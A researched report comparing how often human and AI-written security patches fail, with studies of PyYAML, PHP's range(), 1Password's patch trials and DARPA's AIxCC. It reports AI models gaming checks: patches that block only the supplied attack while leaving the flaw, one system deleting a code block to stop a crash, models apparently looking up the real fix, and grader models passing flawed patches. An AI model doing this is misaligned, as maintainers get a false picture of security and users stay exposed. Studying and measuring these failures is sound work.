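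Attackers also have a reason to prefer variants, because starting from a published flaw saves them much of the work. Stone found that for some of the 2020 zero-days, changing a line or two of an old attack was enough to make a new one. Of the 58 zero-days Google counted for 2021, she considered only two novel (*A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*). At least nine of the 18 counted in 2022 by mid-June were variants, and four of the nine were variants of zero-days from 2021 (Stone, 2022). So her figures are good evidence that poor fixes help attackers, but weak evidence of how common poor fixes are.

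A variant also does not always mean that a fix failed. In one case from 2020, attackers used a flaw in the font code of Apple's Safari browser that resembled one Microsoft had fixed years earlier. Both companies had copied the code from Adobe more than 20 years before and had since changed it separately. Stone did not think that Apple should necessarily have known about Microsoft's fix. In another case, developers of WebKit, the engine inside Safari, fixed a flaw in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016. Attackers were using the flaw by 2022. The 2013 patch worked when it came out, so a study in 2014 would have counted it as a success.

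The numbers are also small and incomplete, since Google can count only attacks that somebody detects and makes public. Its total for 2021 had grown from 58 to 69 by the time of the 2023 review. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025. If Stone's share for 2022 still held, about 37 of these would be variants. But nearly half were in products for businesses, such as firewalls, so that share may not apply.

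### Two attempts to repair PyYAML

PyYAML is a Python library that reads YAML, a text format often used for configuration files. A YAML file can contain plain data, such as names and numbers, but it can also describe Python objects, which the library builds as it reads the file. This is dangerous if a stranger wrote the file, because building certain objects can run the stranger's code. PyYAML therefore has several functions for reading files. `safe_load` is for files from strangers, `unsafe_load` is for trusted files, and `full_load`, added in version 5.1, falls between the two.

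According to Launchpad's *CVE 2020-1747*, an entry on Ubuntu Linux's development site, a hostile file read with the middle option, `full_load`, could run arbitrary code in versions before 5.3.1. The developers responded with a blacklist of properties that a file could no longer set while the library was building an object, but a file could still set any property not on the list.

In July 2020 the software company Red Hat opened a record for a second flaw, *CVE-2020-14343 PyYAML*, noting that the repair was insufficient because a file could still get around the blacklist. An attacker could again use the object-building feature to run any code. The blacklist had blocked some dangerous uses of the feature, but `full_load` would still build objects chosen by a stranger, which was the underlying problem.

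In version 5.4, PyYAML's *Fix for CVE-2020-14343* instead moved a few object-building features from `full_load` to `unsafe_load`, so files read with `full_load` could no longer use them. Red Hat's staff noted the upstream fix in January 2021, six months after they had opened the record. The developers may have tried a blacklist first because it breaks fewer programs than removing features does.

OSV's *CVE-2020-14343* (2021), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, rates the remaining hole critical, at 9.8 out of 10, but Red Hat rated it moderate because programmers already had `safe_load` for untrusted files. Red Hat also found that some of its own products were unaffected because they used `safe_load`, and that another was unaffected because its copy of PyYAML was too old to contain `full_load`.

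Incomplete fixes are not rare among popular Python packages. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also names examples in Pillow, which handles images, and Django, which many websites run on.

### Why fixes fall short

Stone calls a patch "correct" if it ends all exploitation of the flaw and "comprehensive" if developers have applied it everywhere it is needed. She often saw suppliers block only the path used in the proof of concept. The worst example in her 2020 review is JScript, an old component of Microsoft's Internet Explorer that runs scripts in web pages. JScript failed to track some variables that were still in use, so it could free their memory too early. From late 2018 to January 2020, one group of attackers used four such flaws, which differed only in which variables JScript failed to track or what the script was doing at the time. Microsoft patched them one by one,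 and its September 2019 patch did not stop even the proof of concept it was meant to stop. In April 2020, Microsoft had to patch a fifth variant.

Liu and colleagues similarly found that in some of their kernel cases the developer had treated the crash instead of its cause. In 2015, for instance, a developer tried to stop the kernel from using an empty memory address, but the correct repair was a lock, which prevents two parts of a program from working on the same data at the same time.

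Developers also sometimes understand a flaw but miss another place where it occurs. One kernel fix corrected a mistake in several file systems but left it in tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. The photo library's second careless routine, which reads the photographer's name, would be another example. Reports can contribute to these omissions. Qi and colleagues note that a report often identifies only one attack path, so developers repair that place first and discover the others later.

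Other fixes fail because of a mistake in the new code. The developers of XFS, a Linux file system, tried to fix a flaw by rejecting any count above a maximum. But the program stored the count as a number that could be negative, so a very large value could become negative and pass the check. The complete fix came 18 days later. Stone describes the same kind of mistake in an iPhone component, where Apple's fix set a maximum size but no minimum, and attackers exploited the omission.

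Even a small, simple security fix can fail. The median security fix in Li and Paxson's data changed seven lines, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, and most of the faulty kernel patches were also small. The hard part is knowing what else in the program depends on the changed lines.

Researchers therefore often blame a lack of time or of familiarity with the code. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin and colleagues found that developers who had never touched the affected files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes, and that reviewers usually did not know the code well enough either. This is still the most direct evidence on this point, but it is weaker than it seems because the 27% doesn't show how many of the correct fixes also came from newcomers. Sending every repair to the most experienced people also has a drawback, since Qi and colleagues list too much reliance on senior developers among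 the factors behind multiple patches.

The effect of haste is harder to measure. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post that summarises the study of operating systems, describes developers with no time to think about side effects and testers who check only that the reported bug is gone. Qi and colleagues also mention pressure to respond quickly, and Stone accepts that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw thoroughly. None of these sources compares rushed fixes with unhurried ones, so we can only guess how much haste adds to the failure rate. More time does not guarantee a good fix either. After Google's Chrome developers learned that a November 2019 fix was incomplete, they wrote a more cautious one, which introduced another vulnerability.

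### Why the real rate is probably higher

A failed fix appears in these figures only if somebody notices the failure, repairs it and leaves a record linking the two repairs. Liu and colleagues looked for failures without such a record. They grouped the fixes for 1,615 kernel CVEs by the kind of change, picked out changes that developers had repeated across many similar pieces of code, and checked by hand for pieces the developers had missed.

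They found two. One was in the drivers for digital television hardware, where the fix for a 2015 CVE lowered a limit on message length that had been too high but missed some other drivers that had no limit at all. The maintainers later added the checks as an ordinary bug fix, without a new CVE number, so anyone counting CVEs would have missed the failure. The other was a 2017 fix that developers applied to 12 processor types. In 2018 other developers added support for a thirteenth by reusing old code without the fix, which brought back the flaw. It is debatable whether the 2017 patch was incomplete, but the flaw did affect users of the thirteenth processor type.

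Two cases in 1,615 is weak evidence that fixes rarely fail, because the search could find only omissions among similar pieces of code, and only where developers had already repeated the same change several times. It could not have found a fix that treated the symptom, as the JScript fixes did.

PyYAML shows that whether a study finds a failed fix depends on how the failure was recorded. A study that looks for several patches under one CVE number can miss PyYAML's failed fix, because the second fix has its own number. Li and Paxson's search of the project history would probably miss it too, since the developers' description of the second fix mentions neither the first CVE number nor the first change. Liu and colleagues' search of vulnerability databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect" would catch it, but only because someone wrote in the public entry that the earlier fix was incomplete.

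Li and Paxson also missed some failures because they treated changes made within 24 hours of each other as parts of one repair. Liu and colleagues found incomplete fixes that developers had corrected on the same day.

The problem may also be smaller than these studies suggest. An incomplete fix may leave open only a route that is hard to use. The four-system study and much of Li and Paxson's data are more than ten years old, so developers may have improved. Liu and colleagues found fewer incomplete kernel fixes per year after 2010, which they attribute to more careful patching, but undiscovered recent failures could explain part of the decline.

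The undercount makes it harder to compare human fixes with AI fixes. Researchers who attack a new AI-written patch in a laboratory may find a gap on the first day that, in a human-written patch, would have taken six months to surface or never have reached a database. A failure rate above 11% in such a test would therefore not show that AI writes worse fixes than people. To find that out, researchers would have to run the same attacks on human fixes for the same flaws.

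## How often do security fixes written by AI fail?

On difficult flaws, AI models fail more often than they succeed. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a post that the password manager company 1Password published in August and revised in October, describes thousands of attempts by two leading models to repair six recent vulnerabilities. Only 26% of the patches were clean fixes. In other trials from 2026, with different flaws and different checks, the best AI systems repaired between 50% and 71% of flaws correctly. These results aren't directly comparable with the failure rate of about 11% for fixes written by people, because the AI figures describe drafts straight from the model and the human figure describes fixes that maintainers had already released.

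### Six flaws and 6,480 attempts

A model trained on public code may have seen the real fix for an older flaw and can reproduce it from memory. Keith Hoodlet, one of the 1Password researchers, said in an interview that this inflates scores in studies of flaws that are six to 18 months old (Bressers, 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*). In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet therefore chose flaws made public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. Each flaw had to be serious, and the maintainers' fix had to touch several files, functions or paths through the code.

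One of the six was "Copy Fail", a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The others were in the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, Google's command-line assistant Gemini CLI, and Spring AI, a Java toolkit for building applications on AI models.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in three modes: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of an automatic check, and exploring the code freely. They wrote nine prompts for each flaw, varying in style, detail and accuracy. Some gave the wrong cause or the wrong repair. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination of mode and prompt, or 540 per flaw. The two models made 6,480 attempts in total.

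In 400 of these, the model appeared to look for the maintainers' fix, so the researchers left them out of the results. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and the researchers averaged the grades.

### Half the patches left the flaw open

The researchers sorted the remaining 6,080 patches into five classes. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the share in each.

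| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closes the flaw and changes nothing else (a clean fix) | 26.0% |
| Closes the flaw but wrongly changes other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Leaves the flaw at least partly open | 49.3% |
| Closes the flaw but adds a new one | 2.3% |
| Leaves the flaw open and adds a new one | 2.2% |

The last three rows add up to the 53.9% that 1Password counts as outright failures (the shares in the table are rounded). A test that checked only security would count the 20.1% as successes. Some of these patches subtly changed how a program reads expressions, and others rejected valid input along with malicious input.

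Even a complete fix could be "fragile", 1Password's word for a patch that blocks the way to a dangerous operation but leaves the operation in place. For example, the Spring AI toolkit passed users' text to an evaluator, a component that runs short expressions as code, so a stranger could run code on the server. Both models often escaped selected characters, which makes the evaluator treat them as ordinary text. That stops the attack in the proof of concept, but an attacker may find an input that gets past the escaping and reaches the unsafe evaluator. The proper repair replaces the evaluator with a restricted one. PyYAML's developers faced a similar choice between blocking bad input and removing the dangerous feature, and they too began by blocking.

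According to Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, about 37.5% of the complete fixes were fragile. 1Password's research lab says on the company's website that 17% of all the patches fixed the flaw robustly, but Hoodlet told Underhill that it was 17% of the complete fixes. The website is probably right, because 26% of all the patches were complete, and removing the fragile 37.5% of those leaves about 16% of all the patches, close to the website's figure.

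### Wrong advice did more harm than no advice

1Password says the share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the model had only correct information and fell to 15% when the information about the cause or the repair was wrong. The 15% probably counts every complete fix, clean or not, since Underhill reports 15.2% for complete fixes after wrong advice. Yamashita's Japanese article *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」* (2026), which draws on a revised edition of the paper, gives a much lower figure for clean fixes.

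| Advice in the prompt | Complete fixes | Clean fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

In every row, slightly under half of the complete fixes were clean, so the figures are consistent if 7.4% is the correct rate of clean fixes after wrong advice.

Wrong advice cut the success rate by more than two thirds compared with no advice. The models often followed a mistaken instruction even when their own checks had turned up evidence against it. Maintainers who pass a bug report straight to a model run this risk, because a report can easily describe a real crash but get its cause wrong. It would be safer to leave out a doubtful explanation.

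Underhill writes that the most detailed prompts also raised the share of complete fixes, from 51.8% to 76.3%, but did little to prevent new flaws. Models tended to fix the attack route shown in the proof of concept and miss a parallel one next to it, as Microsoft's developers did with JScript.

### What a clean fix costs

An attempt, including the automatic check, cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a success rate of 26%, it takes nearly four attempts to get one clean fix, so the price of a clean fix is about $8 with GPT-5.5 and $11 with Opus 4.8. If only the robust 17% count, it is about $12 and $17. (These sums use the average rate for both models.)

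The four patches come with no label showing which one is clean. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs two hours to judge each one. Finding the clean fix then costs nearly $800 in wages, far more than the $8. 1Password notes that its prices don't include this work.

In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler quotes an argument by Mierczuk and colleagues that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could usually have written a good one. If so, AI drafts of patches for complex flaws save no work, and reviewing the bad ones wastes time. The argument is much weaker for simple flaws, where a reviewer can understand the whole patch at a glance.

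The average also hides large differences between the six flaws. If a model repairs one flaw cleanly half the time but never repairs another cleanly, a team facing the second flaw won't get a clean fix no matter how many attempts it makes.

When 1Password asked the AI companies for comment, Anthropic replied that writing patches had outpaced verifying them. It recommended checking patches by running the code instead of just reading it, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now.

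### Objections to the study

The six flaws were deliberately hard. Wheeler notes that the researchers said so clearly but that news summaries often left it out, as CyberScoop's headline *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* did. The revised paper's title includes "complex, novel vulnerabilities". The median human security fix in Li and Paxson's data changed only seven lines, so 26% is a poor estimate of how AI would do on a typical flaw.

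Another complaint, from the security firm Trail of Bits, is that the study handicapped the models. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the firm's joint programme with OpenAI to repair open-source software. According to Wheeler's summary of its review, the firm found that some prompts told the model to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the researchers used only the default reasoning settings. The misleading prompts make less difference than one might expect, because even when the models received only correct information, 31% of fixes were clean. The effect of the other restrictions is unclear. 1Password has accepted that its constraints may have limited what the tools could do.

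Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack supplied with the flaw, after excluding cases where the model seemed to have used the real fix. Trail of Bits called this figure far too generous as a measure of repair. The 86% covers the first of the four questions about a fix, whether the known attack fails, while 1Password's 26% is meant to cover the first three together.

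The grading is the most serious weakness. flyingpenguin's furious blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) points out that the models' grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. But the errors it lists make the AI patches look better than they were. In Chrome, for example, around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the vulnerability elsewhere in the code, and the graders passed many of them as clean. Correcting those errors would lower the 26%. There may also be errors in the other direction, so the 26% is only a rough figure, but the criticism gives no reason to think the models did much better.

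In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) criticizes the overall quality of the work. She lists arithmetic mistakes, a claim that there was very little earlier research when there was plenty, and a "peer review" that consisted of comments from three people in the industry. These are good reasons to trust the original paper less, but they don't show whether its results are too high or too low.

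Several people in this dispute have a stake in it. 1Password launched its research lab with the paper, which also criticises two patches from the Trail of Bits programme. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits and writes that all of the paper's researchers did too. 1Password published all 6,480 patches, so anyone who doubts the grades can check them.

### Purpose-built repair systems

In 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). Teams entered software that had to find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems analysed 54 million lines of code in the final and took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch. They spent $359,000, including $82,000 on AI models, or about $152 for each successful task.

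The $152 average cost covers more than patches, since a successful task could also be a proof of concept, an assessment of a scanner's report, or a bundle of several results. Dividing the total by $152 gives about 2,400 successes, which must include many cases of different teams solving the same problem. A patch that passed the automatic checks could also still be wrong. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study of the contest in which 16% to 38% of such patches were incorrect, depending on the system.

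Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech whose system was among the top three, later tested ten combinations of general coding tools and newer models on the 63 flaws that organisers had planted in real projects for the final (*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). Each combination got three tries per flaw, with the error messages from any failed try. The researchers then read all 630 resulting patches.

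The best combination repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, or 71%, and the weakest about 36. A similar test with a 2025 model produced 33 correct repairs. About one in five of the best combination's patches that passed every automatic check was still wrong. Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so small differences between them could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the improvement from 33 to 45 in about a year.

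The wrong patches look a lot like bad human ones. The most common fault was changing the program's normal behaviour, and the second most common was repairing the symptom rather than the cause. For example, when a program wrote past the end of its reserved memory, a model might enlarge that memory without fixing the miscalculation that caused the overflow. In one flaw based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, the code relied on a length that the sender had written into the data, the same mistake as in the photo library. Many of the repairs still relied on it.

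### Newer models on a harder test

CyberScoop notes that 1Password did not test more advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on an older set of 300 known flaws, and its patches stopped the supplied attack in 97.3% of cases when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool Codex. However, some of the patches may have come from existing human fixes. Across three coding agents, about 25% of patches were almost the same as the human fix, compared with 11% when the models had only the faulty piece of code to work with.

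To prevent copying, they built a new test of 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They moved each old flaw into a recent version of the same project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorised fix would no longer fit. They also switched off web access and chose only flaws whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report. A patch passed only if it stopped a range of related attacks, matched the output of a properly repaired copy on harmless inputs, and passed the project's tests.

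GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex did best, solving 59.2% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code solved 56.8%. All 11 systems failed on the same 67 flaws. The researchers read the successful patches and found that 7.1% of those from Codex left the cause partly unrepaired. Excluding these lowers Codex's score to about 55%.

The 1Password study also tested Opus 4.8, and the clean-fix rate for the two models together was 26%. A gap that large must come mostly from differences in the choice of flaws, the prompts and the grading, so neither number can be taken as the rate at which AI repairs flaws.

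Newer models helped more than larger budgets. In the same open-source coding tool, OpenHands, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted Codex only from 59.2% to 61.5%, so 1Password's cost limits may not have mattered much. But Shen and colleagues kept every model at medium reasoning effort, and higher settings might do better.

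Even with newer models inside them, the three leading AIxCC systems solved between 29.6% and 48.4% of the tasks, less than the best general coding tools. Team Atlanta's Atlantis did best of the three. Its designers had built in fixed procedures to make up for the weaknesses of earlier models, and Shen and colleagues think these procedures now get in the way. The other two failed mostly for other reasons. Buttercup often could not find the relevant code, and RoboDuck sometimes ended a run early. In one task Buttercup stopped a crash in a network traffic analyser by deleting the whole block of code that read the details of encrypted connections. More often, a system added a check near the crash that blocked the supplied attack but not related ones. Among Codex's patches that stopped the supplied attack but still failed, about half failed this way.

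Two smaller trials gave similar results. In *cve bench*, which tested five models including GPT-5.5, the best model repaired half of 20 real flaws, and 60% under the most favourable conditions. The first version of the test scored the models too harshly, and correcting it raised their results by three to seven points. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Northwestern University researchers found that fixes by the newest Claude model they tried stopped about 90% of crashes but passed the maintainers' tests for only about 61% of the bugs.

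GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest model in any of these trials, and companies have released stronger ones since. The improvement so far suggests that the newer models would score higher, but the trials can't show by how much.

### New flaws in the repairs

A patch that adds a flaw is worse than one that only fails to fix the original, because the maintainers don't know to look for the new flaw. In 1Password's results, 4.5% of the patches added a flaw. Using a different method, Shen and colleagues found that about 4.3% of patches failed their check for new memory errors on harmless inputs.

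The 4.5% rate is too low. The maintainers' first repair of Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error (a miscount by one, like the photo library's extra zero byte), which they corrected in their next change to the code. According to flyingpenguin, the graders used the first repair as their model answer. The researchers later compared the AI patches with the corrected code and found the same error in 248 of the 783 patches for Copy Fail. The graders had caught only 24 of these. Counting the other 224 as new flaws would raise the overall rate from 4.5% to about 8%, provided the graders had not already marked those patches down for something else. The researchers measured the graders' mistakes only for Copy Fail and the Chrome flaw, so the graders may have missed errors in the other four programs too.

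*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) examines ordinary bug repairs, most of them unrelated to security. It compares developers' repairs with those of the older model Llama 3.3 and three AI coding agents, using bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most of the vulnerabilities that Llama 3.3 introduced were in repairs for bug reports that lacked code examples, a description of the expected behaviour, or steps for reproducing the problem.

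This seems to conflict with 1Password's finding that richer prompts did little to prevent new flaws. In 1Password's experiment, the researchers changed the prompt and kept the flaw the same. In SWE-bench, a vague report may be a sign of a poorly understood bug, which is harder to repair safely. Vague reports may also do more harm to older models.

### Can these rates be compared with the human ones?

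The failure rates of AI and human security fixes can't be compared fairly. Li and Paxson estimated that 7% of security fixes were incomplete, but they counted only fixes that a project had already accepted, not any bad versions written earlier. The AI trials count every bad version. Their high failure rates apply directly to a maintainer who would install AI patches without reading them, but someone deciding whether to ask a colleague or a model for a first draft has no comparable figure for people.

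The trials also can't measure how often human fixes fail. Shen and colleagues used a corrected version of the human fix as the standard, and dropped any flaw for which the human fix missed the root cause. 1Password's graders used the maintainers' fix as the model answer. So a human fix would score close to 100% even when it was wrong, as with Copy Fail.

1Password did not ask any engineers to repair the same six flaws for comparison. Flyingpenguin points out that both of the human repairs in the paper that can be checked were faulty at first. One was for Copy Fail. In the other, the maintainers of the web server freenginx turned down a patch from Trail of Bits and wrote their own, which allowed a visitor to crash the server. Two cases are too few to estimate how often human repairs fail, but they show that people also struggle with difficult flaws.

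The 7.1% of Codex's accepted patches that turned out to be partly wrong may be the closest to a like-for-like comparison with human fixes. Those patches had passed a demanding check, as released human fixes have passed review. The figure matches Li and Paxson's 7%, though that could easily be a coincidence. Shen and colleagues read the patches looking for mistakes, which would raise the figure, but their check also relied on a correct repair to compare against, which maintainers don't have when a flaw is new.

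A fair comparison would follow AI patches after maintainers accept them and count the later corrections, as Li and Paxson did for human patches. Patch the Planet could supply some of the data. By 22 June 2026, Trail of Bits had proposed 64 changes to open-source projects, and maintainers had accepted 37 of them. That is not a success rate for AI, because some of the changes add tests or tools rather than fix flaws, and the firm's engineers worked on them alongside the AI. It is also too early to count failures, because the oldest accepted changes have been in use for less than six months, and half of the incomplete human fixes in Li and Paxson's sample took longer than that to be discovered.

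## What does it show when a patch passes its tests?

The same patches can score very differently depending on the test. On the 213 flaws that Shen and colleagues moved into newer code, patches by OpenAI's Codex stopped the supplied attack in 97.2% of cases but passed every check in only 59.2%. Maintainers checking a fix for a new flaw usually have only the easier tests, whether a colleague or a model wrote the fix. A small bug in the programming language PHP illustrates how the tests differ.

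### Two fixes for one PHP crash

PHP's `range()` function lists the values between two limits. `range(1, 4)` gives four numbers and `range('a', 'd')` gives four letters. PHP also lets a programmer mix numbers and text, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, where the quotation marks make the 0 text. The function should turn that text into a number and count down from 9.9 in steps of one. According to bug report GH-13094 from 2024, the call crashed PHP instead.

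*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains the mistake. `range()` has one route for numbers and another for text, and it chooses between them by adding the codes for its two limits. A decimal number has the code 5, ordinary text has 6, and a digit in quotation marks has 7. If the total is below 12, the function takes the number route. The codes for `range(9.9, '0')` add up to 12, the same as for two pieces of ordinary text, so the function takes the text route, treats 9.9 as text, and crashes.

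PHP's developers replaced the sum with a check of each limit's type. If either limit isn't text, the function handles both as numbers. An AI repair tool left the sum alone and added a check later in the function, just before it reads the text. That check stops PHP with an error if either limit isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But with the AI patch, `range(9.9, '0')` gives an error instead of the correct ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9.

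| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss | The AI patch for `range()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code builds | The change is valid code | Everything about how the program behaves | Passes |
| The PoC no longer works | The known attack fails | Other routes to the flaw, and damage to features | Passes |
| Existing regression tests pass | Features that already had tests still work | Anything nobody had thought to test | Passes |
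| The developer's test passes | The program does what the maintainers chose on inputs close to the flaw | Inputs that the test leaves out | Fails |
| Fuzzing finds no crash | None of the inputs tried causes a crash | Wrong results without a crash, and inputs not tried | Would probably pass |

As 1Password notes, the difference between a robust fix and one that changes how a program behaves is often subtle.

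### Stopping the attack and passing the old tests

A patched program that builds may still have the flaw, so the first informative check is to try the attack again. The usual test runs the attack before and after the patch is applied. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the attack also has to work again once the patch is removed. This rules out the possibility that something else, such as a changed setting, stopped the attack. All 23 AI patches in the trial passed. However, the researchers relied on the AI's own record of the runs, and they warn that the check doesn't measure whether a patch is correct in general.

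A test that nearly every patch passes can't distinguish good repairs from bad ones, and it may rank AI systems in the wrong order. In Shen and colleagues' trial, the coding tool OpenHands stopped 96.2% of the supplied attacks when using GPT-5 but only 77.9% when using Gemini 3.5 Flash. After all the checks, however, it had solved slightly more tasks with Gemini, 44.1% against 42.3%.

One reason is that models tend to change code near the crash. A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program failed, and on an older set of 300 flaws, 81% of Codex's patches changed one of them. Human developers had fixed 92 of those flaws outside the listed functions, but 64% of Codex's patches for these 92 still changed a listed function.

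A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows what can go wrong. mruby translates a program into simple instructions and then runs them. If a call passes 15 or more values, the translator should pack them into a list, and the part that runs the instructions relies on this. A wrong number in the translator left some calls with 15 values unpacked, so the part that runs the instructions mistook an ordinary value for a list and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the number, while the AI agent added a check where the crash happened that the first value was a list.

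The agent's patch stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation elsewhere still read the wrong memory. The patch also allowed the program to calculate a wrong answer without any error message. If the first value was a genuine list, it passed the new check, and the program unpacked it as though it held all 15 values.

Existing regression tests could in principle catch such damage, but they normally pass on the old program, so they can't test the patch on an input that crashed it. For example, none of PHP's old tests could have called `range(9.9, '0')`. A patch that changes nothing would also pass them all.

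Running all the tests still helps. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 AI patches for ordinary bugs that had passed the tests in a widely used benchmark. When the auditors ran every test the projects' developers had written, 68 patches failed. The auditors also generated new inputs and used them to compare each patched program with the developers' own repaired version. This flagged 260 patches, 215 of which had passed all the developers' tests.

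A patch can differ from the developers' version without being wrong, though. The auditors examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do with the input in question.

### What a developer's test adds

When maintainers fix a bug, they often add a test that records how the program should behave. For GH-13094, PHP's developers wrote a test that calls `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the result with the ten expected numbers. The PoC can only show whether PHP crashes, but the developers' test also checks the result, so the AI patch fails it.

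Yu and colleagues collected 209 flaws with such tests from 20 C and C++ projects. They ran three repair tools, each with two models from 2025, five times on every flaw. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developer's test. After reading the failures, the researchers attributed more than half to patches that broke documented behaviour, as the one for `range()` did. Most of the rest changed a different function from the one the developers had changed.

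For 28% of the flaws, the tools produced patches that passed the basic tests, but none that passed the developer's test, even with up to 30 attempts. An easy way to use a cheap model is to retry until a patch passes the basic tests, but for these flaws that would always yield a bad fix.

### The Northwestern study

Two of the same researchers, Shi and Xing, also took part in a Northwestern University study that tested a newer model. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026), published in October, collected 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects, 62 of them in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++. Each patched program had to build, survive ten runs of the PoC (some crashes happen only occasionally), pass the existing regression tests and pass the developer's test.

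Le and colleagues included a bug only if the maintainers' own fix passed all four checks, so their study, like the other trials, can't show how AI fixes compare with human ones.

They ran three Claude models, from older to newer, in the same open-source coding tool.

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed existing tests | Passed the developer's test | Failed the developer's test, among patches that stopped the PoC |
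|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

With Opus 4.7, 101 of the 112 patches stopped the attack, but 33 of those, about a third, failed the developer's test and so did not meet the maintainers' standard. The models' results on the existing tests differed little.

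Le and colleagues conclude that models are getting better at stopping the PoC much faster than at writing fixes that maintainers would want. Their figures support this only if progress is measured by the proportional drop in failures. From the oldest model to the newest, failures on the PoC fell by 56%, from 25 bugs to 11, while failures on the developer's test fell by 30%, from 63 to 44. But the share of patches that passed the developer's test rose by 16.9 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the share that stopped the PoC. The share that stopped the PoC is close to its ceiling, so the PoC will soon be useless for measuring progress, but results on the developer's test, which is the better measure, are improving too. Opus 4.7 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, so the gap between the two pass rates may have narrowed further.

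The researchers also tested Sonnet 4.0 without the instructions for building and testing each project. This made little difference for Go and Rust, where nearly every project uses the same few commands. For C and C++, where each project has its own procedure, the instructions raised the share of patches that stopped the PoC from 72% to 92%. The share that passed the developer's test rose only from 28% to 36%. That is two more bugs out of 25, which could be chance because the researchers ran each setting once.

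In another experiment, the model also received the PoC. For the Go bugs, the PoC was a short readable program, and providing it raised the number of patches that stopped the attack from 43 to 59 out of 62. The number that passed the developer's test rose only from 26 to 30. So among patches that stopped the attack, the share that failed the developer's test grew from about 40% to about half. A maintainer therefore learns less from a patch passing a readable PoC if the model had that PoC when writing the patch.

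For the C and C++ bugs, the PoC was usually a file of raw data, and giving it to the model changed neither result. Le and colleagues think this is because raw data doesn't show what the program should do. The experiment can't rule out other explanations, though, because the languages differed as well as the PoCs, and the reports on the C and C++ bugs already contained a crash trace that pointed to the fault.

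### Fuzzing around the change

Fuzzing automatically runs a program on many varied inputs to see whether any makes it fail. To test a patch, a fuzzer can start from the PoC and try thousands of similar inputs. For the photo library, it would soon try a 301-byte caption in place of the 300-byte one, and it might well reach the 256-byte caption that makes the library write one byte too far.

Fuzzing finds more crashing inputs when it starts from the PoC. Shen and colleagues fuzzed each flaw for ten minutes from the PoC and for another ten without it. The first run produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, and the second produced four. When they tested Codex's patches against these inputs, the pass rate fell from 97.2% to 81.7%.

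Older systems did far worse. Meta (2025) had several models repair 113 simple memory flaws in C and C++ code. Each model produced a patch that built and stopped the crash for about 60% of the flaws, but only 5% to 11% of the flaws had a patch that also survived fuzzing and a comparison with the developers' fix. Security experts reviewed 44 patches from one model that had survived ten minutes of fuzzing, and accepted five. Meta's tool could change only one function at a time, and the models are now more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to today's repairs. But they show that when most patches are bad, most of those that survive ten minutes of fuzzing can be bad too.

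A fuzzer needs a rule for what counts as a failure. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) gives two, a crash or a difference from the old program, and neither is fully reliable. The crash rule would not flag the AI patch for `range()`, because an orderly error message isn't a crash.

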